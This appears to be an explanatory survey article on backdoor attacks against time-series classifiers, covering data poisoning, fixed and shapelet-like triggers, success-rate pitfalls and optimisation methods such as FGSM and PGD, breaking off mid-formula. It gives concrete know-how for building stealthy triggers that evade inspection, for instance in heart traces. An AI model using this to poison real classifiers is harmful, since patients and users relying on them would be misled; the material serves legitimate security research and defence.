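# Imperceptible and Generated Backdoor Triggers for Time-Series Classifiers

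## Time-series classifiers, backdoors and triggers

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as the voltage of a heartbeat or the acceleration of a wrist. A time-series classifier assigns each sequence to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "normal beat" or "abnormal beat". A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in the classifier during training. It makes the classifier output a class the attacker chose when the input contains a trigger, which is a particular change to the signal. The classifier works as its owner expects on inputs without the trigger.

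Researchers first studied backdoors in image classifiers, and most of the vocabulary comes from that work. Research on time series is newer, and there is less of it. *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on Time Series Classification in the Frequency Domain* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still described attacks on real-valued series as under-explored.

### Series, classifiers and archives

A series with T time steps and M channels, one for each quantity measured, is a table of T × M numbers. A heart trace from one electrode has M = 1, and a three-axis accelerometer has M = 3. The order of the values matters. Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning* that neighbouring values depend on one another, which the columns of an ordinary data table need not do. Autocorrelation measures this dependence by correlating a series with a copy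 of itself shifted in time.

Most experiments first rescale each series to zero mean and unit variance by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. For example, the readings 10, 12, 14, 12, 10, 8, 6, 8 have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2.45, so they become 0, 0.82, 1.63, 0.82, 0, −0.82, −1.63, −0.82. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) justifies rescaling with a dataset that tracks an actor's hand on video. A classifier that used the hand's absolute height would fail if the camera zoomed or the actor wore higher heels. Rescaling after the trigger is added also removes any trigger that only raises or vertically stretches the whole series.

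Most classifiers in this literature belong to three families of neural network. A convolutional network slides short filters along the series and responds to local shapes. A recurrent network reads the values one step at a time and keeps a running memory of earlier ones. An attention-based network learns how much weight to give each time step when it interprets the others. The attack papers tend to test the first two families, so their results describe somewhat dated targets. Of the 54 new classifiers that Middlehurst and colleagues counted for 2025, 16 were attention-based, 12 were large pretrained models, seven were convolutional and one was recurrent.

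Nearly all the test data come from two public archives. The UCR archive, from the University of California, Riverside, began in 2002 with 16 datasets and reached 128 in 2018, all with a single channel. That year the University of East Anglia released the UEA archive of 30 multichannel datasets. In *The UEA multivariate time series classification archive, 2018*, Bagnall, Dau and colleagues (2018) offered it as a remedy for a field that was still testing on very small and unrepresentative collections. The UEA archive's 2026 successor, Multiverse, holds 133 datasets.

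Many of these datasets are tiny. *Deep learning for time series classification* (2018) reports that 85 of the UCR datasets have between 16 and 8,926 training series each. BirdChicken, which is often used in attack papers, has two classes, with 20 training series and 20 test series in total. Poisoning a tenth of the training set means altering two series, and each misclassified test series lowers accuracy by five percentage points. Dau and colleagues compared their results for a fully deterministic classifier with another researcher's and found differences of up to 6% on some datasets, because one copy of the data had six decimal places and the other had eight. Small differences between attacks on datasets like these therefore mean very little.

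### Poisoning

The idea of a backdoored network goes back to *BadNets* by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017). They copied a random share of the training images for a standard handwritten-digit classifier, brightened one or a few pixels in the bottom right corner of each copy, changed its label and retrained the network. In the tests with a single bright pixel and a single target digit, the error on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. On images with the bright pixel, the network gave the attacker's digit at least 99.91% of the time. A user who checks the model on held-out data sees nothing wrong, because those data contain no triggers.

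An attacker backdoors a time-series classifier in the same way. Starting from a clean pair (x, y), where x is the series and y its true class, the attacker makes a triggered version x′, either by adding a pattern, x′ = x + p, or by replacing a segment of x. The attacker then labels x′ as the target class k. The classifier is then trained on a mixture of clean pairs (x, y) and poisoned pairs (x′, k). The trigger is fixed if p is the same for every series and sample-specific if the attacker computes a new p for each one.

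Let the rescaled series above belong to class 1, and let the attacker want class 2. Adding p = (0, 0, 0, 0.3, −0.3, 0.3, 0, 0) gives

x′ = (0, 0.82, 1.63, 1.12, −0.30, −0.52, −1.63, −0.82).

No value has moved by more than 0.3, a little under a tenth of the distance between the highest and lowest values. *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) lets its triggers move any single value by at most a tenth of that distance, a limit called the amplitude bound. A replacement trigger might instead overwrite the first two values with the series' maximum and minimum, giving (1.63, −1.63, 1.63, 0.82, …), which moves the second value by 2.45. In both cases, the pair (x′, class 2) enters the training set.

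Training then looks for weights θ that make the sum of two losses small over the data:

ℓ(f_θ(x), y) + ℓ(f_θ(x′), k).

Here f_θ is the classifier and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The first term is small when the classifier labels clean series correctly, and the second is small when it assigns triggered series to the target class. Since x and x′ differ only by the trigger, the network can keep both terms small only by learning to detect it. Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters in their digit classifier that only detected the trigger. An adversarial example is an input changed at test time to fool a model, and it can work even if nobody has tampered with the model.

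The poisoning rate is the share of training series that carry the trigger, and it should be checked carefully in each paper. Gu and colleagues add triggered copies and keep the originals, so "10%" of 500 series means 50 copies among 550, or 9.1%. Jiang and colleagues also use 10%. Huang and colleagues use 50% backdoor data to train every attack they compare, which they describe as an ideal setting for the attacker, and their success rates apply to that setting.

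### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Almost every experiment can be summarized by its attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy. ASR is the share of triggered test series that the model assigns to the attacker's class. Clean accuracy is the share of untouched test series that it classifies correctly. An attacker wants both to be high, but high values don't always mean that the attack works well.

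An ASR means little without its chance level, which depends on the number of classes C and the counting rules. In the single-label setting, all triggered series share one target class, and the experimenter must decide whether to count series already in that class. In the random-label setting, each series gets a randomly drawn wrong class as its own target. With classes of equal size, a model with no working backdoor scores as follows.

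| Behaviour of the model | Single-label, all series counted | Single-label, target-class series left out | Random-label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right, ignores the trigger | 1/C | 0 | 0 |
| Guesses at random | 1/C | 1/C | 1/C |
| Always outputs the target class (in random-label, any one fixed class) | 100% | 100% | 1/C |

The choice between the middle columns can reverse the interpretation of a result. With a fixed burst at the start of the series, Jiang and colleagues report an ASR of 48% to 52% on the two-class BirdChicken data. If every triggered series counts, the trigger had no effect. If target-class series are excluded, it flipped about half of the remaining series. Their definition, the share of poisoned test series predicted as the target class, fits either reading. The second is more likely because a defence later cut that ASR to zero with almost no change in clean accuracy,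 and a working two-class model would be very unlikely to reach zero if target-class series were counted.

When Huang and colleagues reran TSBA, the attack that Jiang and colleagues propose, its average random-label ASR was close to what random guessing would give. It was 14.4% on a dataset with seven classes, 22.9% with four and 11.8% with eight, compared with 14.3%, 25% and 12.5% for guessing. A model that ignored the trigger would have scored lower, roughly 5% on the eight-class dataset given its error rate there. So the triggers disturbed the model's predictions but did not steer them to the class the attacker wanted.

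The last row of the table describes a real failure. *TrojanTime* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports an ASR of 100% for one network, MACNN, on the TwoPatterns data with each of five triggers. Its clean accuracy fell from 100% to 25.9% each time. A network that gave every input the same answer would produce these results.

Clean accuracy reveals the collapse in that case, but not on Earthquakes, which has two classes and 139 test series. The ASRs that Dong and colleagues report for this dataset are all multiples of 1/35, which suggests that they counted 35 series from the non-target class and left out 104 from the target class. A model that always output the target class would then score 104/139 = 74.8% on clean data and 100% on triggered data, and thirteen of their twenty Earthquakes results match both numbers. The untouched networks scored between 71.2% and 77.0% on clean data, so a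 collapsed model's clean accuracy is within the normal range, and in some rows it is slightly higher than the untouched network's.

Class imbalance can make accuracy misleading, so Dau and colleagues recommend also reporting balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class. With two classes, a model that always predicts the same one gets only 50% balanced accuracy. Another easy check is to run the triggered series through an unpoisoned model and measure how often it outputs the target class without a backdoor.

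### Who trains the model, and who might notice

Attack papers use two main threat models. In the first, the attacker trains the model and distributes it. Gu and colleagues considered a company that pays a cloud provider to train its model, or a user who downloads a trained network and adapts it. The attacker sees all the data, controls every step of training and can keep adjusting the trigger and classifier to each other. Dong and colleagues study a harder variant, in which the attacker obtains someone else's trained model and alters its weights without access to the training data.

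In the other threat model, the attacker only contributes data. The victim collects series from outside, some of them poisoned, and trains on them as usual. Jiang and colleagues test both threat models, as TSBA-A and TSBA-B, and allow the attacker in TSBA-B to know which network the victim will use.

The difference determines who or what could detect a trigger. A victim who downloads a model never sees the poisoned training series. The victim can examine the model's weights and test it on private data, where it will perform well. The trigger first appears when the attacker uses it, so only a monitor at the point of use could spot it, such as a nurse watching the trace or software that rejects odd-looking input.

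A data contributor has to evade more checks. A person may plot the training series, and may well plot all of them if there are only 20 or even 500. An automatic check may search for outliers, near-duplicates or suspicious labels. After training, the attack must still get past the monitor at the point of use. The wrong label on a relabelled series is also a clue. A cardiologist who sees a plainly normal beat labelled as abnormal has reason to be suspicious even without seeing a trigger. If the clean original is also in the training set, a search for near-identical series with different labels would find the pair, however small the trigger.

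### Why a series leaves less room than an image

Gu and colleagues' digit images are tiny compared with photographs, but each still has 784 values (28 × 28 pixels), whereas a series in ECG5000, a dataset of single heartbeats, has 140. The bottom right corner of the digit images is always dark, so a bright pixel there never occurs by accident and doesn't disturb anything the classifier uses, but a heartbeat series has no such unused region. Jiang and colleagues note more generally that series have fewer dimensions and degrees of freedom than images, which makes it hard to raise the ASR without making the trigger easier to see.

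This is worse for the attacker because people view time series as line plots. Each value is drawn as a height next to its neighbours, so one that is out of step makes a visible kink, whereas a slightly wrong pixel in an image is only a slightly wrong shade among hundreds of others. A trigger could imitate the blemishes in real recordings, such as mains hum in heart traces, but only some kinds of signal have blemishes that would hide it.

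The shortage of room applies only to short series with one or a few channels. Such series are common in the attack papers, and eight of the 13 datasets that Jiang and colleagues use have a single channel. By contrast, each series in DuckDuckGeese, a set of bird-call recordings in the UEA archive, has 1,345 channels and 270 time steps, or more than 363,000 values, which is too many to inspect by eye.

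## Fixed patterns and shapelet-like segments as triggers

A fixed trigger is the simplest kind because the attacker designs it once and can then add it to any signal without further computation. But a defender who finds the pattern in one series can search for it in all the others. Researchers have tried several fixed patterns on time-series classifiers, with conflicting results.

### The patterns

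Jiang and colleagues tested three patterns as baselines for TSBA, which uses a generator network. Two overwrite 5% of the time steps (seven in a 140-step ECG5000 heartbeat) with values that alternate between the series' highest and lowest. One of these covers the start of the series, and the other covers peaks or troughs. The third pattern imitates the power-line noise that recording equipment often adds to heart traces. It repeats along the whole series, with an amplitude of 10% of the series' range.

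The "static" attack that Huang and colleagues tested replaces 15 steps of a series with Gaussian noise, random values drawn from a bell curve. Each target class has its own noise segment. Fifteen steps are about 5% of a series in UWave, a gesture dataset, but half of a series in RacketSports, a set of smartwatch recordings.

The oldest example is BackTransfer, which Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models*. It targets users who download a trained "teacher" network and adapt it to their own task. For heart traces, the trigger is a short segment of signal, which *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes as a triangular wave. An optimiser shapes this trigger, but the attacker then uses the same one everywhere. Wang and colleagues first chose neurons that pruning and fine-tuning were unlikely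 to disturb, then searched for a segment that activated them strongly. They also required an autoencoder, which compresses its input and rebuilds it, to reproduce the triggered signal with little error, because defenders use poor reconstruction as a sign of tampering. Finally, they retrained parts of the teacher on inputs reverse-engineered from the network itself, since they assumed the attacker had no training data.

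Wang and colleagues report 97.2% accuracy on clean time series, and gains in attack success rate of 27.1% to 56.1% against defences that prune or retrain the network. The gains don't show how often the trigger worked. Jiang and colleagues point out that the attack converted heart traces into images and used image methods on them. The results are therefore weak evidence about networks that read a series directly.

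### Three sets of results

Jiang and colleagues tested their baselines on 13 datasets with three networks each, poisoning 10% of the training series. The extreme-value patterns reached ASRs of 42% to 62%. Power-line noise reached 64% to 81%, and had a higher ASR than both extreme-value patterns in all 39 combinations of dataset and network. Jiang and colleagues concluded that abrupt local changes make poor triggers for time series, because the network may not be sensitive to them and the signal's own peaks may mask them. They think a good trigger changes the whole series smoothly.

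The extreme-value patterns also lowered clean accuracy, for instance from 96% to 88% for a convolutional network on BirdChicken when the block was at the start. This drop would be expected if the network often failed to detect the trigger, because many of the poisoned series would then be ordinary series with wrong labels.

Huang and colleagues compared their attack, FreqBack, with static noise and several other attacks on five networks and eight datasets. Two of the networks are recurrent (BiRNN and LSTM), two are convolutional (CNN and TCN), and one (DynamicConv) adds self-attention to convolutions. Half the training data carried a trigger. Every attack had three rounds. In each round, the attacker generated new triggered data against the current network, then trained the network until it stopped improving. Huang and colleagues tested static noise only in the random-label setting, so the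 network had to learn a separate pattern for each class.

Static noise had an average ASR ranging from 44.8% on UWave to 86.4% on ElectricDevices, a set of household electricity readings. Results varied widely around these averages. Of the 40 combinations of network and dataset, 16 reached an ASR of at least 95% and 13 fell below 50%. On UWave, the CNN gave the attacker's class for 98.9% of triggered series, while the LSTM did so for 15.9%, close to the 12.5% expected from random guessing.

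Dong and colleagues designed TrojanTime, a two-stage attack, for attackers who have no training data. In the first stage, the attacker resizes series from an unrelated dataset to fit the victim's network, then alters each one step by step, following the network's gradient, until the network assigns it to a chosen class. Repeating this for every class produces pseudo-data that cover all of the network's outputs, though the series may look nothing like the real data.

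In the second stage, the attacker makes a triggered copy of every pseudo-series and continues training. If f_θ is the original network, f_θ′ the altered one, x a pseudo-series, T(x) its triggered copy and k the target class, the loss is the average of

‖f_θ′(x) − f_θ(x)‖² + λ · ℓ(f_θ′(T(x)), k),

with λ = 1. Here f gives the logits, which are the raw class scores before the network turns them into probabilities. The first term, called logit alignment, keeps the altered network's scores close to the original ones when there is no trigger. The second term teaches it the backdoor. The attacker also freezes the batch normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network using averages and variances learned from the real data. If these layers kept updating, they would adapt to the pseudo-data instead.

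Both precautions mattered when Dong and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time in ablation tests. For the convolutional network InceptionTime on ECG5000, unfreezing batch normalisation cut the ASR from 100% to 19.6%. On Coffee, removing logit alignment cut clean accuracy from 92.9% to 53.6%. Using the unrelated data without first pushing them towards each class left clean accuracy on Coffee high but reduced the ASR from 100% to zero.

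Dong and colleagues tested five triggers on four networks and eight UCR datasets. They used the fixed, random and power-line configurations of Jiang and colleagues, with power-line noise at three wavelengths. Their ranking was the reverse of the one Jiang and colleagues found.

| Test | Trigger | Share of training data with a trigger | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Extreme values at the start | 10% | 52% |
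| Jiang and colleagues | Extreme values over peaks or troughs | 10% | 54% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Power-line noise | 10% | 74% |
| Huang and colleagues | 15 steps of Gaussian noise | 50% | 70% |
| Dong and colleagues | Fixed segment | 50% | 86.3% |
| Dong and colleagues | Random segment | 50% | 90.3% |
| Dong and colleagues | Power-line noise, three wavelengths | 50% | 66–67% |

The reversal also appears within a single dataset, ECG5000. With an LSTM, Jiang and colleagues report 55.2% for extreme values at the start and 74.7% for power-line noise. With LSTMFCN, which combines an LSTM with convolutions, Dong and colleagues report 72.1% for the fixed segment and at most 12.7% for power-line noise.

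### Why the results might disagree

Networks that collapsed to predicting a single class inflate the average ASRs that Dong and colleagues report. In 50 of their 160 tests, the ASR is exactly 100% and clean accuracy is exactly what a network would score by always predicting the same class. MACNN on TwoPatterns, with 25.9% clean accuracy and 100% ASR, is one example. Without those 50 tests, the average ASR is about 81% for the fixed segment, 85% for the random segment and 50% to 55% for power-line noise. Collapse raises the average for every trigger, but most for power-line noise, so excluding the collapsed networks widens the gap that needs explaining between power-line noise and the two segments.

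Individual results can also be unstable. In the main experiment with the fixed segment, LSTMFCN on Coffee kept 100% clean accuracy and reached an ASR of 84.6%, which is consistent with a stealthy backdoor. In the ablation tests, the full method with the same type of trigger reached an ASR of 100%, but clean accuracy was only 46.4%, too low for the classifier to be useful.

The poisoning rate is a more likely reason that short segments failed for Jiang and colleagues but worked for Dong and colleagues. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on healthcare AI that includes experiments, gives the clearest evidence. The trigger was a short cosine wave in single-channel heart recordings, and the target was a 13-layer convolutional network that had won a 2017 competition on the same data. With a trigger covering 2% of each recording, the ASR was 0% when 1% of the training data were poisoned and 97.67%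 when 5% were. Clean accuracy fell only from 85.08% to 83.05%. With 10% poisoned and a trigger covering 5% of the recording, the ASR was nearly 100%.

*Active Poisoning* (2024) also reports effective fixed triggers at a 5% poisoning rate, on classifiers of brain signals. A regular pulse, a sine wave, a sawtooth wave and a random pulse all worked, though the regular pulse generally had a lower ASR than the others. The attack usually worked better when the attacker selected which series to poison instead of choosing them at random. Since 5% was enough in both studies, the 10% that Jiang and colleagues used was not too low for fixed triggers in general.

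The length of the trigger probably also matters. The heart recordings in *SoK* last at least nine seconds with 300 measurements per second, so a 2% trigger has at least 54 steps, enough to draw a recognisable wave. Series in ElectricDevices have 96 steps, so a 5% trigger has only about five. On this dataset, Jiang and colleagues report an ASR of 47.1% against a TCN when the trigger is extreme values at the start of the series, while Huang and colleagues report 98.5% against a TCN when it is 15 steps of noise. The lower figure is unlikely to be due to too few poisoned examples, since a tenth of the training set is almost 900 series.

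A short trigger can still work if enough of the training data contain it. The block that Dong and colleagues borrowed covers only about seven steps of an ECG5000 series in its original form, and InceptionTime learned it perfectly when half the data were triggered. Together, the results suggest that an attacker can compensate for a short trigger by poisoning more data, or use a longer trigger and poison less. *SoK* supports this for heart recordings, where the ASR rose with both trigger length and the amount of poisoned data. None of these studies varied the two together on the short archive series, so the explanation remains a conjecture there.

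The number of examples per trigger may also explain much of the variation in ASR between datasets in the static-noise tests. If each training series has one triggered copy and the target classes are spread evenly, UWave provides about 44 examples of each noise segment (average ASR 44.8%), Epilepsy 55 (63.3%) and RacketSports 60 (71.5%). Climate, Eye and ElectricDevices provide about 107, 160 and 1,275 examples, and all three average between 85% and 87%. Two datasets don't fit this pattern. Synthetic provides 400 examples but averages 71.0%, and Stock provides 107 but averages 56.3%, though the networks could barely classify even Stock's clean series. The number of classes also varies between datasets, and eight segments are harder for a network to tell apart than two.

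Some of the networks seem to have memorised particular triggered series without learning a rule that applied to new ones, which is a further sign that they had too few examples. Huang and colleagues found that static noise had an average ASR of 90.9% on the RacketSports training series but only 71.5% on the test series. On Epilepsy, the averages were 79.0% and 63.3%.

Huang and colleagues offer a different explanation, that static noise disturbs frequencies to which the network is not sensitive. In their measurements, recurrent networks respond more to slow changes and the other networks to faster ones, while static noise mostly adds medium-speed changes. This fits the TCN's high average ASR of 93% over the eight datasets. However, the recurrent BiRNN and the convolutional CNN have almost the same ASR, 75% and 76%, and DynamicConv, which should be sensitive to the faster changes, has the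 lowest, 50%. Frequency may contribute to the differences in ASR, but it doesn't predict which networks will learn this trigger.

The attacker controlled training in all three sets of results, so that control cannot be the main difference between them. A fixed trigger can also work without it, as in *SoK*, where the attacker could only change data and did not know the network's design. However, the way the victim trains the model does affect the attack's success. The same survey tested federated learning, in which many participants train on their own data and a server averages the resulting models. When 30 of 100 participants poisoned 40% of their data, the ASR was 65.4%, even though about 12% of all the data were poisoned. Averaging with the clean participants' models probably weakened the backdoor.

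The poor results that Dong and colleagues got with power-line noise remain unexplained. They argue that replacing a segment changes the frequency content of a series more than adding a weak wave does, and they cite the higher ASR of the shortest wavelength as support. But the average ASRs for the three wavelengths are 67.3%, 66.9% and 66.0%. These differences are far too small to support the argument, and the order changes when the collapsed networks are excluded.

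A more likely reason is that their networks learned the trigger from pseudo-data. A segment that overwrites the signal looks the same whatever signal it replaces, so a network that detects it in unrelated data will also detect it in real data. An added wave mixes with the signal, so a network that learned to detect it in one kind of signal may miss it in another. Jiang and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of data, so their networks did not face this problem. Running Dong and colleagues' attack with the real training set instead of the pseudo-data would test this explanation.

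### What a shapelet is

Even when these patterns work, most are easy to see. Jiang and colleagues themselves describe the extreme-value trigger as a block of high variation and the power-line trigger as a suspicious sawtooth across the entire signal. An obvious remedy is a local pattern that could plausibly belong to the data, and shapelet research provides a precise way to find one.

A shapelet is a short subsequence whose presence helps to tell one class from another. As aeon's *Shapelet based time series machine learning*, a guide to an open-source toolkit, explains, the usual method slides the candidate along a series and records the distance at its best match. For a shapelet S with l values and a series X with T values,

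dist(S, X) = min over i of √[(s₁ − x_i)² + (s₂ − x_{i+1})² + … + (s_l − x_{i+l−1})²],

where i runs from 1 to T − l + 1.

For example, let S = (0, 2, 0), a small spike, and X = (1, 0, 2, 1, 0). There are three places to put S:

- Against (1, 0, 2), the differences are −1, 2 and −2, so the distance is √9 = 3.
- Against (0, 2, 1), the differences are 0, 0 and −1, so the distance is √1 = 1.
- Against (2, 1, 0), the differences are −2, 1 and 0, so the distance is √5 ≈ 2.24.

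The smallest of these is 1, so dist(S, X) = 1. The position of the spike does not affect the result, as long as the whole spike fits inside the series.

The next step is to measure how well this distance separates the classes. A threshold τ splits the dataset D into D₁, the series with dist(S, X) ≤ τ, and D₂, the rest. The entropy of a set measures how mixed its classes are:

E(D) = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c,

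where p_c is the share of series in class c. The information gain is the reduction in entropy that the split produces:

IG = E(D) − (|D₁|/|D|) E(D₁) − (|D₂|/|D|) E(D₂).

Suppose there are four series of class A and four of class B, so E(D) = 1. Three A series lie within the threshold distance of S and form D₁, while the other A series and all four B series form D₂. D₁ contains only one class, so its entropy is 0. D₂ is one-fifth A and four-fifths B, so its entropy is 0.72. The information gain is 1 − 0 − (5/8)(0.72) = 0.55, on a scale from 0 for a useless split to 1 for a perfect one. An exhaustive search tries every subsequence of the chosen lengths and keeps those with the highest gain.

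Most of the shapelet methods in aeon rescale the shapelet and each window to zero mean and unit variance before comparing them, so a faint copy of the shape matches as well as a large one. Learned shapelets, which an optimiser such as gradient descent builds from scratch, need not occur in any training series.

Convolutional networks do something similar to shapelet matching. If W is a window of the series, then

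‖S − W‖² = ‖S‖² + ‖W‖² − 2 S·W.

A convolutional filter with weights S computes the dot product S·W with each window W of the series. Among windows with the same ‖W‖, the one closest to S gives the largest response, so a network with such filters can in principle learn to detect a short trigger wherever it appears. However, many time-series networks then average each filter's responses over the whole series, and a match lasting a few steps may contribute little.

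### A trigger that looks natural

Someone inspecting a heart trace expects to see heartbeats and some common recording faults, so if a trigger looks like either, its shape alone won't raise suspicion. The trigger must still join the surrounding signal smoothly and fit its position, because even a normal heartbeat can look wrong if it comes too soon after the previous one.

A natural-looking pattern can be a less effective trigger because it also occurs in clean series. Suppose the training set has 500 clean series, and the attacker adds 50 triggered copies labelled as the target class. If the pattern occurs naturally in five clean series from other classes, 50 of the 55 series that contain it have the target label, so it is a strong predictor that the network can learn as a trigger. If it occurs naturally in 100, only 50 of 150 do. The network must then either ignore the trigger, which lowers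 the ASR, or misclassify clean series that contain the pattern, which lowers clean accuracy. Mains hum has this problem as a trigger in heart traces because real recordings often contain it, which is also what makes it plausible.

A pattern typical of a class other than the target is harder to use as a trigger. Suppose the trigger is a shapelet of class A and the target class is B. Clean series train the network to associate the pattern with A, while poisoned series train it to associate the same pattern with B. To fit both, the network would have to detect that the pattern was inserted, for example from its position or an imperfect join, but an attacker who wants the trigger to look natural will try to remove those signs.

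A pattern typical of the target class avoids this conflict and makes the false label more believable. But the network may predict the target class simply because it has learned to recognise that class. The attack would then work without poisoning, and testing the pattern on an unpoisoned network would show this.

The most promising trigger is probably a plausible but rare pattern, such as an unusual recording fault. An attacker could use the shapelet distance to search for a segment that few clean series match closely. The usual shapelet search instead looks for a segment that many series of one class match and series of other classes don't. A learned version could penalize matches with clean series.

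Nobody appears to have tried using extracted or learned shapelets as backdoor triggers. Xiang and colleagues list seven backdoor attacks on time-series classifiers, and by their descriptions none uses shapelets as triggers.

The closest related attack is BadTime, which targets forecasting models. These predict future values instead of a class, and the attacker wants them to predict a chosen shape. Xiang and colleagues search the data for the places where the next values most resemble that shape, and use the segments just before them as the starting point for the trigger. They then optimise the trigger and the model in turn, with penalties for abrupt changes and for values outside the historical range. Removing any one of the attack's design elements increased the error in producing the chosen shape by 31% to 89%. The starting segments are naturally connected to the attacker's goal, so their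 equivalent in an attack on a classifier would be a pattern typical of the target class.

### Shapelets in attacks at test time

Shapelets do appear in SFAttack, a method for making adversarial examples (Gu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations*). It aims to change the network's prediction to any wrong class while concentrating the perturbation in one part of the series.

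They first find the shapelet with the highest information gain for each class. They then compute the gradient g, which gives the direction in which changing the series most affects the network's output, and divide it into a part g_s inside the shapelet region and a part g_r outside it. Each step of the attack uses the direction

p = g_s/‖g_s‖ + 0.1 · g_r/‖g_r‖.

Both fractions have length 1, so the change outside the shapelet is a tenth as long as the change inside it and makes up only about 1% of the total squared change. SFAttack then filters out slow changes, which its designers believe people notice more easily. It repeats the process ten times, targeting the class of the most similar series with a different label.

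Gu, Zhong and colleagues tested SFAttack on heartbeats, gestures and speech sounds with three classifiers. It changed the predicted class for about 83% of series on average, compared with about 81% for the best of six other attacks. They also report a reduction of about 17.4% in the size of the change, measured by the L2 norm (the square root of the summed squared changes). These success rates are not comparable with backdoor ASRs, because any wrong class counts as a success here.

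Several design choices contribute to the improvement, so the ablation test is better evidence of what shapelets add. On the heartbeat data, replacing the shapelet region with a random segment of the same length lowered the success rate only from 82.60% to 81.93%, while the size of the change to the input rose from 13.25 to 15.28. Targeting the shapelet therefore made the attack slightly less conspicuous by this measure but hardly more successful.

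Even this test is of limited use, because the "local" region covers half the series. On average, a randomly placed segment of that length overlaps between half and three-quarters of the shapelet region, so the two versions altered many of the same time steps. A much shorter region would make the comparison clearer and would be closer to the short triggers that backdoor attacks use.

Gu, Zhong and colleagues also present a theorem that changing the shapelet is more effective than changing the rest of the series. Their derivation shows that a small change of size ε confined to one region can increase the loss by at most about ε times the length of the gradient there. Changing the shapelet is therefore more effective only if the network's gradient is larger inside it than outside. High information gain doesn't guarantee this, because it is a property of the data and the network may rely on other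 parts of the series.

These results carry over to backdoors only in part, because SFAttack changes features that the network already uses, whereas a backdoor teaches it to use a new one. Placing a trigger over the shapelet might still help by hiding evidence for the true class. The closest test is by Jiang and colleagues, who compared extreme values at the start of a series with the same values over its peaks or troughs. Covering the peaks or troughs raised the ASR by an average of 1.63 percentage points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.53. Peaks are not necessarily shapelets, but if hiding prominent features helped much, the gain in ASR should have been larger.

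## Triggers found by optimisation

An attacker who designs a trigger by hand has to guess what the network will learn to detect. An attacker with a copy of the network can instead use an optimisation algorithm to adjust the trigger's values until the network's output shifts towards the target class. This can produce a single trigger for all series or, more often, a separate one for each.

### Why the aims conflict

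For a series x and a target class k, the attacker wants a trigger p that makes the loss ℓ(f_θ(x + p), k) low. The trigger should also be small, for example with no value larger than a bound ε, and the trained network must still classify clean series correctly.

Effectiveness and size conflict because a small trigger has little influence on the network. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the series. A small trigger changes the loss by roughly g₁p₁ + g₂p₂ + … + g_T p_T, so with every |p_t| at most ε, it can lower the loss by at most about

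ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_T|).

Halving the bound halves this limit. The sum also has one term per value, so it tends to be smaller for a short series than for an image.

Clean accuracy falls for a different reason. The smaller the trigger p, the closer x + p is to x, and the more sharply the network has to bend the class boundary to separate them. Clean series near the bend may then be misclassified. The attacker can't calculate this loss of accuracy from the trigger alone and has to train a network with the trigger to measure it.

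### Weighted sums and constraints

The simplest way to handle several aims is to add them up and minimise

α · (attack loss) + β · (size of the trigger).

The weights α and β set how much extra size the attacker will accept for a given gain in effectiveness, and they are hard to choose. In *LADDER*, a paper on image backdoors, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2024) set β = 1 − α and trained ten times at each value of α on a standard set of small photographs. As α rose, the triggers became larger and failed less often. But almost all the change happened between α = 0.425 and 0.475, and repeated runs at 0.45 gave very different results.

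A weighted sum can also miss good compromises altogether. Suppose an attacker has three options, and scores each on failure (the share of series on which the attack fails) and size, both from 0 to 1:

| Option | Failure | Size | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size trigger | 0 | 1 | 1 − α |
| Slightly smaller trigger | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.5α |
| No trigger | 1 | 0 | α |

The middle option does not have the lowest sum for any value of α. Below α = 0.5 the best choice is no trigger, and above it the best choice is the full-size trigger. A jump like this might explain the sudden change that Liu and colleagues saw. An attacker who cannot exceed a size of 0.8 wants the middle option, and can get it by minimising failure subject to that limit.

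Multi-objective optimisation keeps the aims separate. One trigger dominates another if it is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. None of the three options dominates another, but the middle one dominates a trigger with failure 0.4 and size 0.9. The algorithm discards dominated triggers and returns the rest, so the attacker can compare the trade-offs before choosing. In the constrained version, triggers must also stay within hard limits.

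LADDER takes this approach. It keeps a population of candidate triggers and makes new ones by recombining and randomly altering them. To score a candidate, it poisons some data, retrains a stand-in for the victim's network for 20 epochs, measures the result and restores the old weights. Most of the triggers it found had the combination of size and success that Liu and colleagues wanted, while those from the weighted sum did not. But the weighted-sum triggers altered pixels and LADDER's altered low frequencies, so the formulation may not explain the whole difference.

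### FGSM, PGD and JSMA

Three simpler methods come from research on adversarial examples for images. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2019) applied existing adversarial attacks to time series to make classifiers less confident at test time. The attacker builds triggers with these methods by perturbing each series towards its target class, labelling it as that class and training the network on the result.

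All three can be followed on the series x = (0, 0.71, 1.41, −0.71, −1.41), which belongs to class 1. The target is class 2. Let a very simple classifier compute the score

s = 0.5x₁ − x₂ + 0.2x₃ + 0.8x₄ − 0.1x₅

and give class 2 the probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). For this series s is about −0.85 and P is 0.30. The loss towards class 2 is −log P, and its gradient is −(1 − P) times the five weights:

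g = (−0.35, 0.70, −0.14, −0.56, 0.07).

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step that moves every value by the full bound:

x′ = x − ε · sign(g).

With ε = 0.3, this gives x′ = (0.30, 0.41, 1.71, −0.41, −1.71), and P rises to 0.48. The classifier still gives class 1 a slightly higher probability, so training on the pair (x′, class 2) has to change the prediction to class 2.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

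x_{j+1} = clip(x_j − a · sign(g_j)).

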